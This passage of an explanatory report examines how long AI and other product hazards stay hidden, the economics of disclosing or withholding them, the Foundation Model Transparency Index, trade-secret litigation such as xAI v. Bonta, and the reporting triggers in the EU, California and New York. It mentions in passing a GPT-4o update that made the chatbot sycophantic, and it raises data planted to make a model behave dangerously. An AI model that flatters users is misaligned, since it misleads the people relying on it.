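Each delay in the table runs from the date the hazard or hidden change was first in use to the date people outside the company or agency learned of it.

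| Case | Start | Outsiders learn of it | Delay | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM's redesigned switch | Summer 2006 | Spring 2013 | Almost 7 years | Consultant for a crash victim's family |
| Boeing's MCAS | May 2017 | November 10, 2018 | 18 months | Boeing, after a crash |
| FDA's second database | Late 1990s | March 2019 for its full scale | About 20 years | Journalists |
| Epic's first sepsis model | 2018 | June 2021 | About 3 years | Researchers at a customer's hospital |
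| GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | By April 27, 2025 | About 3 days | Users and OpenAI |

These delays are not a fair sample, because the table includes only hazards that somebody eventually found. A similar table drawn up in 2012 would have left out both the ignition switch and the FDA's second database, although each was already years old. Including hazards that are still hidden would probably lengthen the average delay. On the other hand, the table also leaves out hazards that companies found early and fixed without much fuss, because people write long inquiries about disasters.

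Publicity can't explain the difference between three days and several years, because the GPT-4o update was itself unannounced. It had far more users than the other products and a more visible fault, and OpenAI could reverse it in a day. To measure the effect of an announcement, researchers would need to compare similar hazards in similar products, some announced and some not.

Some of the delays also involved conduct worse than failing to publicize a change. DeGiorgio denied the change when a colleague asked about it directly. The House committee accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment," though Boeing and the FAA suggested that the plane's certification had complied with the rules. An AI company that doesn't publicize a routine update is doing something much milder, and it may answer honestly when a researcher or regulator asks. Epic's model is a better comparison, since hospitals knew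 they were using it and mainly lacked independent evidence of how well it worked.

Physical defects such as a weak switch or a faulty sensor cause accidents in normal use, and the victims have good reason to complain. But a model's ability to help with a biological weapon may cause no harm until someone tries to use it that way. Ordinary users won't come across it, and a would-be attacker who does has no reason to report it. Because harmless use does little to reveal such a capability, it could stay hidden for as long in a product with 500 million users as in a much smaller one.

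Some capabilities are also too dangerous to wait for repeated reports of harm. Five flattering conversations are an acceptable amount of harm for discovering that a chatbot is sycophantic, but a single successful attack with a pathogen could kill more people than both 737 MAX crashes. For such capabilities, outsiders have to measure the product directly, as the Michigan researchers did. The Michigan team could compare the model's scores with 38,455 real hospitalizations, but people testing for weapons capabilities have to rely on questions and simulated tasks.

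## Why companies disclose or stay silent

AI companies run many of these tests themselves, and outsiders usually learn the results only if the company publishes them. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied a similar situation in which a seller knows how risky its product is and the buyers don't. One early prediction was that nearly all sellers would reveal the truth even if no law required it.

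### The unraveling argument

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument independently in 1981. As *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) summarizes it, sellers of good products disclose their quality so that they can charge more. Buyers then think worse of the sellers who are still silent, which gives the best of those a reason to disclose too. Economists call this process unraveling.

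Suppose four sellers offer products that look identical. Each would be worth $100 without hidden risks, but the expected losses from those risks are $0, $10, $20 and $30 respectively. If all four sellers say nothing about their risks, buyers deduct the average expected loss of $15 and pay $85.

The sellers with risks of $0 and $10 could get $100 and $90 by proving how safe their products are, so both do. Buyers now know that a silent seller's risk is either $20 or $30, so they deduct the average, $25, and pay $75. The seller with the $20 risk then discloses it to get $80. Buyers can now infer that the remaining silent seller has the $30 risk, so they pay $70, the same price that seller would get by disclosing it.

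Hotz and Xiao give two reasons to doubt that markets work this way and so make disclosure laws pointless. First, buyers change what they buy when disclosure becomes compulsory, which they would have no reason to do if they had already guessed the truth. Second, industries fight disclosure laws. US car dealers lobbied successfully against a federal rule on inspecting used cars and disclosing the results. Restaurants opposed displaying hygiene grades in Los Angeles, and hospitals opposed reporting serious medical errors.

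### When silence pays

The example assumes that disclosure is free. In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed how the result changes when disclosure is costly. A seller may have to pay outside testers, or its rivals may benefit from the information. Suppose disclosure costs each seller $12.

| Hidden risk | Price if the seller discloses it | What the seller keeps after paying $12 |
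|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $88 |
| $10 | $90 | $78 |
| $20 | $80 | $68 |
| $30 | $70 | $58 |

When every seller stays silent, buyers pay $85, and only the safest seller does better by disclosing. Once it discloses, buyers deduct $20, the average risk of the other three, and pay those sellers $80. The seller with the $10 risk would keep only $78 by disclosing, so all three stay silent, and buyers can't tell a $10 risk from a $30 one.

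This outcome depends partly on what buyers expect. If buyers had assumed from the start that only the two riskiest sellers would keep quiet, they would have paid a silent seller $75, and the seller with the $10 risk would have disclosed it too. More suspicious buyers can therefore lead the same sellers to disclose more.

A seller can also earn more by staying silent when buyers don't know whether it has the information, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose disclosure is free again, and there are eight sellers, two at each level of risk. Only one seller in each pair has tested its product. The testers that found risks of $0 and $10 disclose them. The six silent sellers are the four that never tested and the two that found risks of $20 and $30. Their average risk is $18.33, so buyers pay $81.67. The seller that found a $20 risk would get only $80 by disclosing it, so it stays silent.

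Polinsky and Shavell (2010) write in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that sellers that hide known risks "ride on the coattails" of those that don't know their own risk. A seller that hasn't tested can't easily prove it, because an outside auditor can't be sure no test results are hidden. For the same reason, outsiders couldn't tell why Google's safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late.

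The biggest obstacle to disclosure in AI is that buyers have little reason to worry about harm to other people. A travel firm that buys a chatbot will lose money if the chatbot misquotes fares, but if the same model helps somebody make a biological weapon, almost all of the harm falls on people who aren't customers. If buyers bore only a tenth of each cost, the four risks would cost them $0, $1, $2 and $3. No seller could gain more than $3 by disclosing, so if disclosure cost $12, all four would stay silent.

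Hotz and Xiao give another reason to stay silent, which applies even when disclosure costs nothing. In their model, two rival products differ in style as well as quality. If both sellers reveal that their quality is high, some buyers who had a favorite will see the products as near substitutes. The sellers will then have to compete harder on price, so both may earn more if buyers don't learn the quality.

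### Salad dressing and restaurant grades

In a study published in 2000, the economist Alan Mathios tested the unraveling argument by comparing supermarket sales of salad dressing before and after a US law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, the low-fat dressings already carried labels and most of the fattier ones did not, as the argument predicts. But the unlabeled dressings varied a lot in fat content, and the fattiest lost sales once they had to carry a label. Unraveling had therefore stopped partway, and buyers had not worked out from the missing labels which dressings had the most fat.

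A better-known study, published by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie in 2003, seemed to show that disclosure also makes products safer. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie compared hospital admissions for food-borne illness there with those in the rest of California, and estimated that the grades had reduced admissions by about 20%.

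That estimate did not hold up when Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reexamined it in 2019 with more complete data. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterward anyway. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement.

### Compulsory disclosure can discourage testing

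A law that requires companies to disclose what they know can discourage them from learning more. In Matthews and Postlewaite's model (*Quality Testing and Disclosure*, 1985), sellers test their products and disclose the results unless the law requires disclosure.

In the example of the eight sellers, buyers under a compulsory rule assume that a silent seller hasn't tested, and they pay it $85. A seller that tests is equally likely to get $100, $90, $80 or $70, which also averages $85, so it gains nothing by paying for a test.

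When disclosure is voluntary, a seller that tests gets $100 or $90 if the result is good. If the result is bad, it can stay silent and get $81.67. Its average is $88.33, which is $6.67 more than an untested seller gets, so a test is worth buying at any price up to $6.67.

Polinsky and Shavell use a richer model in which buyers differ in how much they want the product. The seller then benefits from testing even under compulsory disclosure, because it can adjust its price to the result, but it always benefits less than under voluntary disclosure. Either rule can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure makes better use of existing test results, while voluntary disclosure leads to more testing but lets companies hide bad results. They could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger.

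In their model, the extra tests benefit society only when they show that a product is safe, because people then buy products they would otherwise have avoided. People looking for dangerous AI capabilities need the bad results, so extra tests with secret results would do little for them directly. The company could still use a bad result to make its product safer, but the model treats each product's risk as fixed. Including such repairs would strengthen the case for a voluntary rule, since a secret test that leads to a repair is better than no test.

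The result also depends on three assumptions: sellers start out knowing no more than buyers, a test reveals the exact risk, and buyers draw the right conclusions from silence. The government must also have some chance of discovering whether a company holds test results, or it couldn't enforce a compulsory disclosure rule. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a government can demand documents and sworn testimony, which private auditors can't.

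The effect of compulsory disclosure also depends on liability. If sellers must compensate buyers for all harm, even when they weren't careless, buyers stop worrying about the risk and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. If sellers must pay only when careless, those in the model take enough care to avoid paying, and compulsory disclosure again discourages testing.

Testing can sometimes be reduced without loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that makes something more valuable from information that only reveals its value in advance. In his model, sellers have too much incentive to gather information when disclosure is voluntary, and he favors compulsory disclosure for them. In the example of the eight sellers, all eight products sell whatever the tests show, so the money spent on testing changes only how much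 each buyer pays. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are more useful, because a developer can respond to the results by adding safeguards or holding the model back.

*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* concludes that compulsory disclosure is no longer ideal when sellers already know more than buyers before investigating, and that a voluntary rule can do better under certain conditions. AI developers are in this position because they have seen how their earlier models behaved and know what went into the new one.

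### Requiring the tests as well

If compulsory disclosure discourages companies from testing their products, the government could also require them to test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that their objection to compulsory disclosure would disappear if the government could regulate testing perfectly. They doubt that it can, because regulators know too little about the products and the cost of testing.

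In the US, bicycle makers have to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers have to test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but not for longer, and they don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic. A required AI test could have similar gaps. For instance, if a rule had called for 16 attempts at a hacking exercise, the test could easily have missed the ability OpenAI found when it gave ChatGPT agent 30 attempts.

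Even imperfect testing rules can be useful, as with drinking water. In the late 1990s, US law began requiring water suppliers, which already had to test for contaminants, to send customers yearly reports on contaminants and violations. In a 2008 study of 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003, Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead estimated the reporting rule's effect on larger suppliers, which had to mail the reports directly to customers. They estimated that it reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

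Most households can't switch water suppliers, so the improvement probably came from complaints, political pressure or embarrassment rather than lost sales. Publicity might affect AI companies in the same way, even when the people at risk aren't their customers. But water suppliers run standard tests for a fixed list of contaminants, while AI developers have no comparable list and their tests go out of date as models improve.

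Disclosure rules would also discourage some AI tests more than others. A company that wants to sell a coding model has to test how well it finds and fixes bugs, and the results reveal a lot about the model's hacking ability. The company has no such commercial reason to test whether the model could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. A testing requirement would therefore matter more for biological weapons than for hacking.

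### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest measure of what AI companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company disclosed enough.

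Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. Another 30 cover the model's capabilities, risks, safeguards and release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. The researchers used an AI agent to help collect public information on the other six. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their entries, and scores rose by almost ten points on average.

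The final average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the drop from 2024 as a real decline, with the caveat that the criteria are new. The set of companies and the way researchers obtained the information also changed.

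| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 58 | 41 |
| Companies scored | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that prepared their own reports | 14 | 7 |
| Indicators | Same 100 as in 2023 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Average for the nine companies scored in both years | About 55 | About 49 |

The fall shrinks from 17 points to about six when only the nine returning companies are counted. The four companies new in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) all scored below average. Even the six-point fall is partly due to stricter questions. On one indicator, for example, companies used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now they must say which ones they specifically trained for.

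Some companies became less open. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and the company's score fell from 60 to 31.

Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. One company that declined said it wasn't an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Companies may therefore stay silent for reasons other than hiding a dangerous product.

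Wan and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. It still appeared to be the latest edition in early December 2026.

The index measures quiet deployment only indirectly. It scores each company on one released flagship model, so a company loses no points for keeping a stronger model in-house. All 13 companies earned the point for publishing a log of changes to their models, but that indicator doesn't cover whether the log is complete, so a company could earn it and still make silent updates. Six of the companies disclosed no protocol for numbering versions and retiring old ones, which makes it harder for customers to know which version they are using.

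### Advertising the capability but not the hazard

Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities when they released it. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model's risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability scores help sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits.

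The unraveling argument also helps explain why companies publish coding scores more readily than results on dangerous capabilities. A model that codes badly hurts its buyers, who know that every serious developer measures coding ability and so find a missing score suspicious. Much of the harm from dangerous capabilities falls on third parties, and buyers can't tell whether the company ran the tests. Publishing the results may also help rivals or attackers and invite lawsuits. A company can therefore advertise a capability as a strength without covering its hazards in the safety report. OpenAI came close to this when it released GPT-5.4 Pro with capability scores but no separate safety results.

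Companies with more demanding buyers disclose more in the index, as we would expect if buyers' suspicion drives disclosure. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points. The seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged about 23. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks and so asks more questions.

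With so few companies, other explanations are possible. Amazon sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39. IBM's model cost about $10 million to build, so IBM may have fewer valuable secrets to give away than companies with much larger models. The five large companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues think that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one.

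Publishing a score isn't enough for the unraveling argument to hold, because buyers must also be able to check it. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Companies can also choose which results to show. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart shows one model with low lifetime costs. The chart may be accurate, but the buyer still has to wonder what it leaves out.

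Outsiders can sometimes infer a dangerous capability from an advertised one, such as hacking skill from a high score on repairing software. A high score on general science questions is weaker evidence that a model could help a novice make a weapon. Neither score shows whether the company's safeguards would stop an attacker.

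## How trade secrecy limits what outsiders learn

Few laws require companies to publish test results, so a company can usually keep them private without a legal justification. Trade-secret law matters when someone tries to force disclosure. The company can then argue that the information is its property, and lawmakers who expect this argument often write trade-secret exceptions into disclosure laws.

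### What counts as a trade secret

Under federal and California law, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner doesn't have to register it. xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in a lawsuit described below, lists typical precautions. Employees sign confidentiality agreements and can see only the datasets their work requires, and only while the project lasts. When a company handles test results this way, fewer employees can notice a danger and warn someone.

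The owner of a trade secret can sue people who steal it or break a promise to keep it, but generally can't sue a rival who discovers the same thing independently or works it out by taking apart a product bought legally. This is one reason to sell a model through an API, where customers receive only its answers, instead of letting them download it and study its weights directly. A rival can still train its own model to imitate the answers.

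A patent protects an invention for up to 20 years from filing, even against people who discover it independently. In return, the inventor must describe the invention well enough for another expert to reproduce it, and patent offices generally publish applications after 18 months. For many AI techniques, the protection isn't worth the disclosure. A developer would struggle to prove that a rival was using its patented data-cleaning method on private servers, and the method might be obsolete long before the patent expired.

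### Following one test result

Suppose a developer finds that its new model takes over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, while the previous model never succeeded. The result could pass through four filters before reaching outsiders.

| Stage | What happens to the result | Who still learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The company shares it only with people who need it | Some staff, and any outside testers under contract |
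| Publication | The company cuts it from its safety report | Nobody new, though readers may learn that the company left something out |
| Confidential filing | The company sends the full result to a regulator | Officials who handle the file, and any agencies they may share it with |
| Public-records request | The regulator refuses to release it | Nobody new, unless the requester sues and a judge reads the file |

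California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety information but lets them redact it to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The state also leaves trade secrets out of its own public reports, according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

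At the last stage, the company may not need to show that the result is a trade secret. SB 53 exempts developers' reports on serious incidents and on the risks of their internal models from California's public-records law. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information as well as trade secrets. Courts used to ask whether releasing such information would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019. Information now counts as confidential if the company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under a promise of privacy.

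Each of these decisions could be reasonable on its own, but they keep the result from independent researchers who might have found a flaw in the test or recognized the same ability in another company's model.

Whether the result is a trade secret depends on how much detail it contains. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explains that companies can more easily claim secrecy for specific instructions than for general facts, which give rivals less to copy. The company would therefore have a stronger claim to secrecy for the prompts and scaffold used in the hacking test than for the score of six out of ten. The score still has some value to a rival because it shows that the ability can be achieved.

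### Pesticide data and Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

The leading US case on safety data and trade secrets, *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), concerns pesticides. Before selling a pesticide, a company must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit health, safety and environmental data. Monsanto sued over changes to the law that let the EPA publish such data and use it when considering rivals' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are covered by the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation.

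Whether publication would be a taking depended mainly on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed over the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No specific promise of secrecy | No |
| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | Secrecy for data that qualified as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 30, 1978 | Notice that the EPA could publish safety data | No |

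O'Connor, the only justice to dissent in part, thought publishing the pre-1972 data would also be a taking. The Court did not forbid publication even for the middle period. Monsanto could seek compensation afterward, so the government could publish if it was willing to pay.

The U.S. Supreme Court explained in a footnote that a trade secret is valuable because it gives its owner an advantage over competitors. If published data show that a pesticide is harmful and sales fall, the maker loses money because customers value the product less, and that loss is not the taking of a trade secret. By the same reasoning, an AI developer couldn't demand compensation merely because a published result about its model's hacking ability frightened customers. It would have to show that publishing the result helped its rivals.

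### xAI v. Bonta

A California law, AB 2013, is now testing how far these protections extend to AI. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the training data behind any system they offer to Californians. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there is, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers releases back to January 2022. It exempts some security, aviation and defense systems but has no exception for trade secrets.

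xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. The next day it posted a brief summary that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing.

xAI argued that its data sources, the size of its datasets and its cleaning methods are trade secrets, and that California would be taking them without compensation. One version of this claim treats the law as an outright seizure, like taking land for a road. Hattingh knew of nobody who had won such a claim over trade secrets. The more conventional version is that the law would damage the property so badly that it amounts to a taking. Courts judge this by weighing the owner's loss, the nature and purpose of the government's action, and what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested.

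On the last point, xAI noted that it began developing models in early 2023, before a legislator introduced the bill in January 2024. Hattingh answers that California already required companies to disclose the chemicals in cleaning products and pesticides, and that AI regulation was so new that developers should have expected more of it. In 2023 xAI was in roughly the same position as Monsanto before 1972: it had secrets but no specific promise that the government would never publish them. The law is weakest where it applies to old models, because xAI can't avoid the requirement by deciding not to release them.

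On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had written about the industry in general terms instead of identifying secrets of its own. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the company never alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

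xAI's other main claim was that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by forcing the company to publish statements against its will. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use for such laws:

- Strict scrutiny requires a compelling state interest and a law that fits it narrowly. Laws rarely survive it.
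- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case, is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, and most laws pass it.

California and its supporters want the lenient test. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting the state, compares the summary to an ingredient label. Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI products, but noted that the Supreme Court had used *Zauderer* only in cases about misleading advertising. He found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win the speech claim, which was not enough for an injunction.

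Bernal did not decide whether California had demanded more than necessary, whether any particular xAI dataset is a trade secret, or whether the law covers models that a company licenses from somebody else. The answer to the last question could determine whether customers of a product like Cursor's Composer 2, which is built on Moonshot's model, learn anything about the data used to train the original model.

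xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US. At a hearing on November 18, 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to the newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused the case in his own court during the appeal. Since the appeal concerns only the injunction, a win for California might not settle whether the law is constitutional.

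The decision could also affect laws on safety reports. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI on free speech grounds could endanger laws in California, New York and Illinois, while a ruling on trade secrets would threaten them less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already exempt trade secrets, so they are less open to the property claim.

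They may be more vulnerable to the speech claim than AB 2013 is. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts rather than judgments, and the Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that made online services report on their products' risks to children. In November 2026, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations but temporarily blocked required reports on climate-related financial risk. If judges treat AI similarly, a state could require a developer to publish its model's score on a hacking test with less legal risk than if it required the developer's opinion of how much danger that score indicates.

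### Training data and capabilities are different secrets

AB 2013 would not have forced the developer in the earlier example to reveal its hacking result, because a list of data sources doesn't show what a model can do. xAI argued in its motion that consumers care about how a model performs and that reports from developers or outside testers are far more useful to them than information about datasets. It also pointed out that AB 2013 doesn't require developers to warn the public about dangers. Whatever the courts decide about training data, these are good arguments for publishing safety results such as test scores, which don't show how a company trained its model.

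If a model saw the test questions during training, a high score may show only that it remembers the answers. A group of AI researchers and nonprofits told the Ninth Circuit that not disclosing training data can hide this problem, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Hattingh adds that knowing the data's sources would help outsiders assess the risk that someone has planted data to make a model behave dangerously.

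### The case for secrecy

Companies spend heavily on finding good data and learning how to use it, and they would have less reason to do so if rivals could copy the results cheaply. Even a partial list of sources could help a rival. Most developers already know the obvious sources, so a competitor would look only for the unfamiliar ones and try to acquire the same data.

Suing after a leak protects a company less well than keeping the secret. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI in June 2026. xAI had accused OpenAI of benefiting from confidential information held by former xAI employees, but the judge found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used any such information. A company may never learn what a rival did with a leaked secret, and a court cannot undo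 what the rival's engineers have learned from it.

Sharing information with a regulator also gives thieves another place to steal it from. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers had stolen records, including background checks, on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. An agency with full safety files from every major AI developer would be an attractive target. Files that described how testers got a model to break into a network, or which safeguards had failed, could help criminals as well as competitors, so a developer would have good reason to withhold them even if it had no competitors.

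These reasons apply much more strongly to the methods behind a dangerous result than to the result itself. An attacker who learns that a model succeeded six times in ten still has to get access to the model, defeat its safeguards and work out how the testers used it.

### How often developers invoke secrecy

There is little evidence on how trade secrecy limits what outsiders learn about AI. Nobody appears to have counted how often AI developers cite trade secrets when they leave something out of a safety report. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what companies disclose, but its scores don't show why information is missing.

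In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training methods, citing both competition and safety. The report did include results from safety tests, so OpenAI hid more about how it built the model than about what the model could do. This one case doesn't show how often companies withhold dangerous results.

Because SB 53 requires developers to describe their redactions, researchers may eventually be able to count them. The count would still miss results that a company never put in the document, and a vague description might not show whether the redacted passage was a test score or an engineer's name.

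### Sharing more without publishing everything

Confidential filing gives the full result to officials who may be able to act on it. It suits prompts and weaknesses in safeguards, which few outsiders need to see. But if the officials misjudge a result, no independent researcher can correct them, and other people may miss a useful warning, as surgeons did when the FDA kept most stapler reports out of its public database. A promise of permanent secrecy also creates the problem from the middle period of the Monsanto case, since the government may have to pay if it later decides to publish. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by stating in advance when officials may release a filing. US pesticide law, for example, lets the EPA disclose even manufacturing details when necessary to protect people from an unreasonable risk.

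Summaries can inform the public without revealing methods, but companies tend to keep them vague when the law allows it. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's AB 2013 summary covers its systems together and uses broad categories such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. Readers can't learn much about any one model from such a summary. A safety summary would be more useful if the law specified its contents. For the hacking test, these could include the number of attempts and successes, the previous model's score, and whether the safeguards were on.

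A delay works best for information that becomes less dangerous with time. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the same delay could suit a description of a new jailbreak. It would work less well for a capability score, because customers might get the model before outsiders saw the score. A developer could instead publish the score immediately and the method later.

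Vetted auditors can examine the full evidence and publish their conclusions. Courts already allow similar inspections in lawsuits. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case brought by authors, the court issued a 2024 order protecting OpenAI's training data while the authors' side inspected it. xAI cites the order as evidence that such data are trade secrets, but the order also shows that outsiders can examine trade secrets without making them public. An auditor is less useful if the company can remove awkward findings. The four companies in METR's assessment could do so when METR drew on their private information. A regulator could choose the auditor and settle disputes over what to redact.

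Pesticide law offers another approach. The public can ask the EPA for safety data on a registered pesticide, but requesters must affirm that they don't represent a multinational pesticide company. The law also limits how rivals can use the data to register their own products, and in some cases requires them to pay for it, so the original company keeps some of the value of its research even after others have read it. This would be harder to do for AI, because US developers don't need to register a model before selling it, and a rival could use what it had read without telling anyone.

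## What makes a company tell a regulator

Trade-secret exemptions matter only once a law requires a company to hand something over. Each such duty has a trigger, such as training a very large model or putting one on sale. None of the main AI laws forbids launching a model without publicity, but quiet deployment matters legally when it avoids a trigger. This can happen, for example, when a law covers new models and the company treats a much stronger product as a setting of an old one.

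Four sets of rules matter most for frontier models:

- **The EU's AI Act** has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026, as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing those rules, for instance by demanding information or recalling a model. A voluntary Code of Practice offers companies one way to comply.
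- **California's SB 53** took effect on January 1, 2026.
- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
- **Executive Order 14409**, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets up voluntary testing and doesn't require AI developers to do anything.

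### Training size

A company might have to report a model as early as training. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the EU AI Act's test for "systemic risk," or after it becomes clear that the model will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can also designate an unreported model, and it must publish a list of systemic-risk models, leaving out trade secrets.

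California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 calculations. Both count later training as well as the original run, so a model that took 9 × 10^25 calculations to pre-train and 2 × 10^25 to refine would qualify, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Neither state counts the computing that a model uses to answer questions, so a setting that runs the model ten times for each answer adds nothing to the total.

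The states' threshold determines which models the laws cover, but crossing it doesn't in itself require a notice about the model. Most of the stricter duties apply only to a "large frontier developer," which must also have had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates. Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, may well fall below that revenue limit. If so, it wouldn't have to give either state summaries of its internal risks, however capable its models were.

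### Release and modification

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) treats a frontier model as deployed when its developer lets somebody outside the company use, change or copy it, or build it into other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A restricted release to a few partners who use the model for real work counts as deployment, so a company can't avoid the law just by keeping the public out.

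A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a frontier model that is either new or "substantially modified." A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results in the report. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that became the final RAISE Act, uses almost identical wording.

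Neither state defines "substantially modified." Each tells large developers to explain in their own published safety frameworks how they decide.

A company that follows the Code must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report, a detailed account of the model's risks, tests and safeguards, by the time it places the model on the EU market. A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available commercially. Release through an API, a chatbot or a mobile app counts, according to the law firm Freshfields.

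The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code requires an update when a company has reason to believe that something has "materially undermined" its argument that the risks are acceptable. Its examples include further training, access to additional tools and more computing per answer. If the company makes the change deliberately and offers it to customers, it must finish a new risk assessment first. The Code therefore deals directly with settings like GPT-5.4 Pro, while the state laws leave companies room to argue that such a setting is the same model.

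### Internal use

California and New York both require large developers to send officials a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, normally every three months. A California developer can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state in writing, but New York has to agree to the change. California's emergency services agency, Cal OES, has opened a portal for the filings, which its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes as confidential.

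The EU position is less clear. The European Commission's *General FAQ* indicates that duties can apply to a model used in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. These duties might cover a model that writes most of a company's production code, but probably not an experimental model that staff are only testing.

### Incidents

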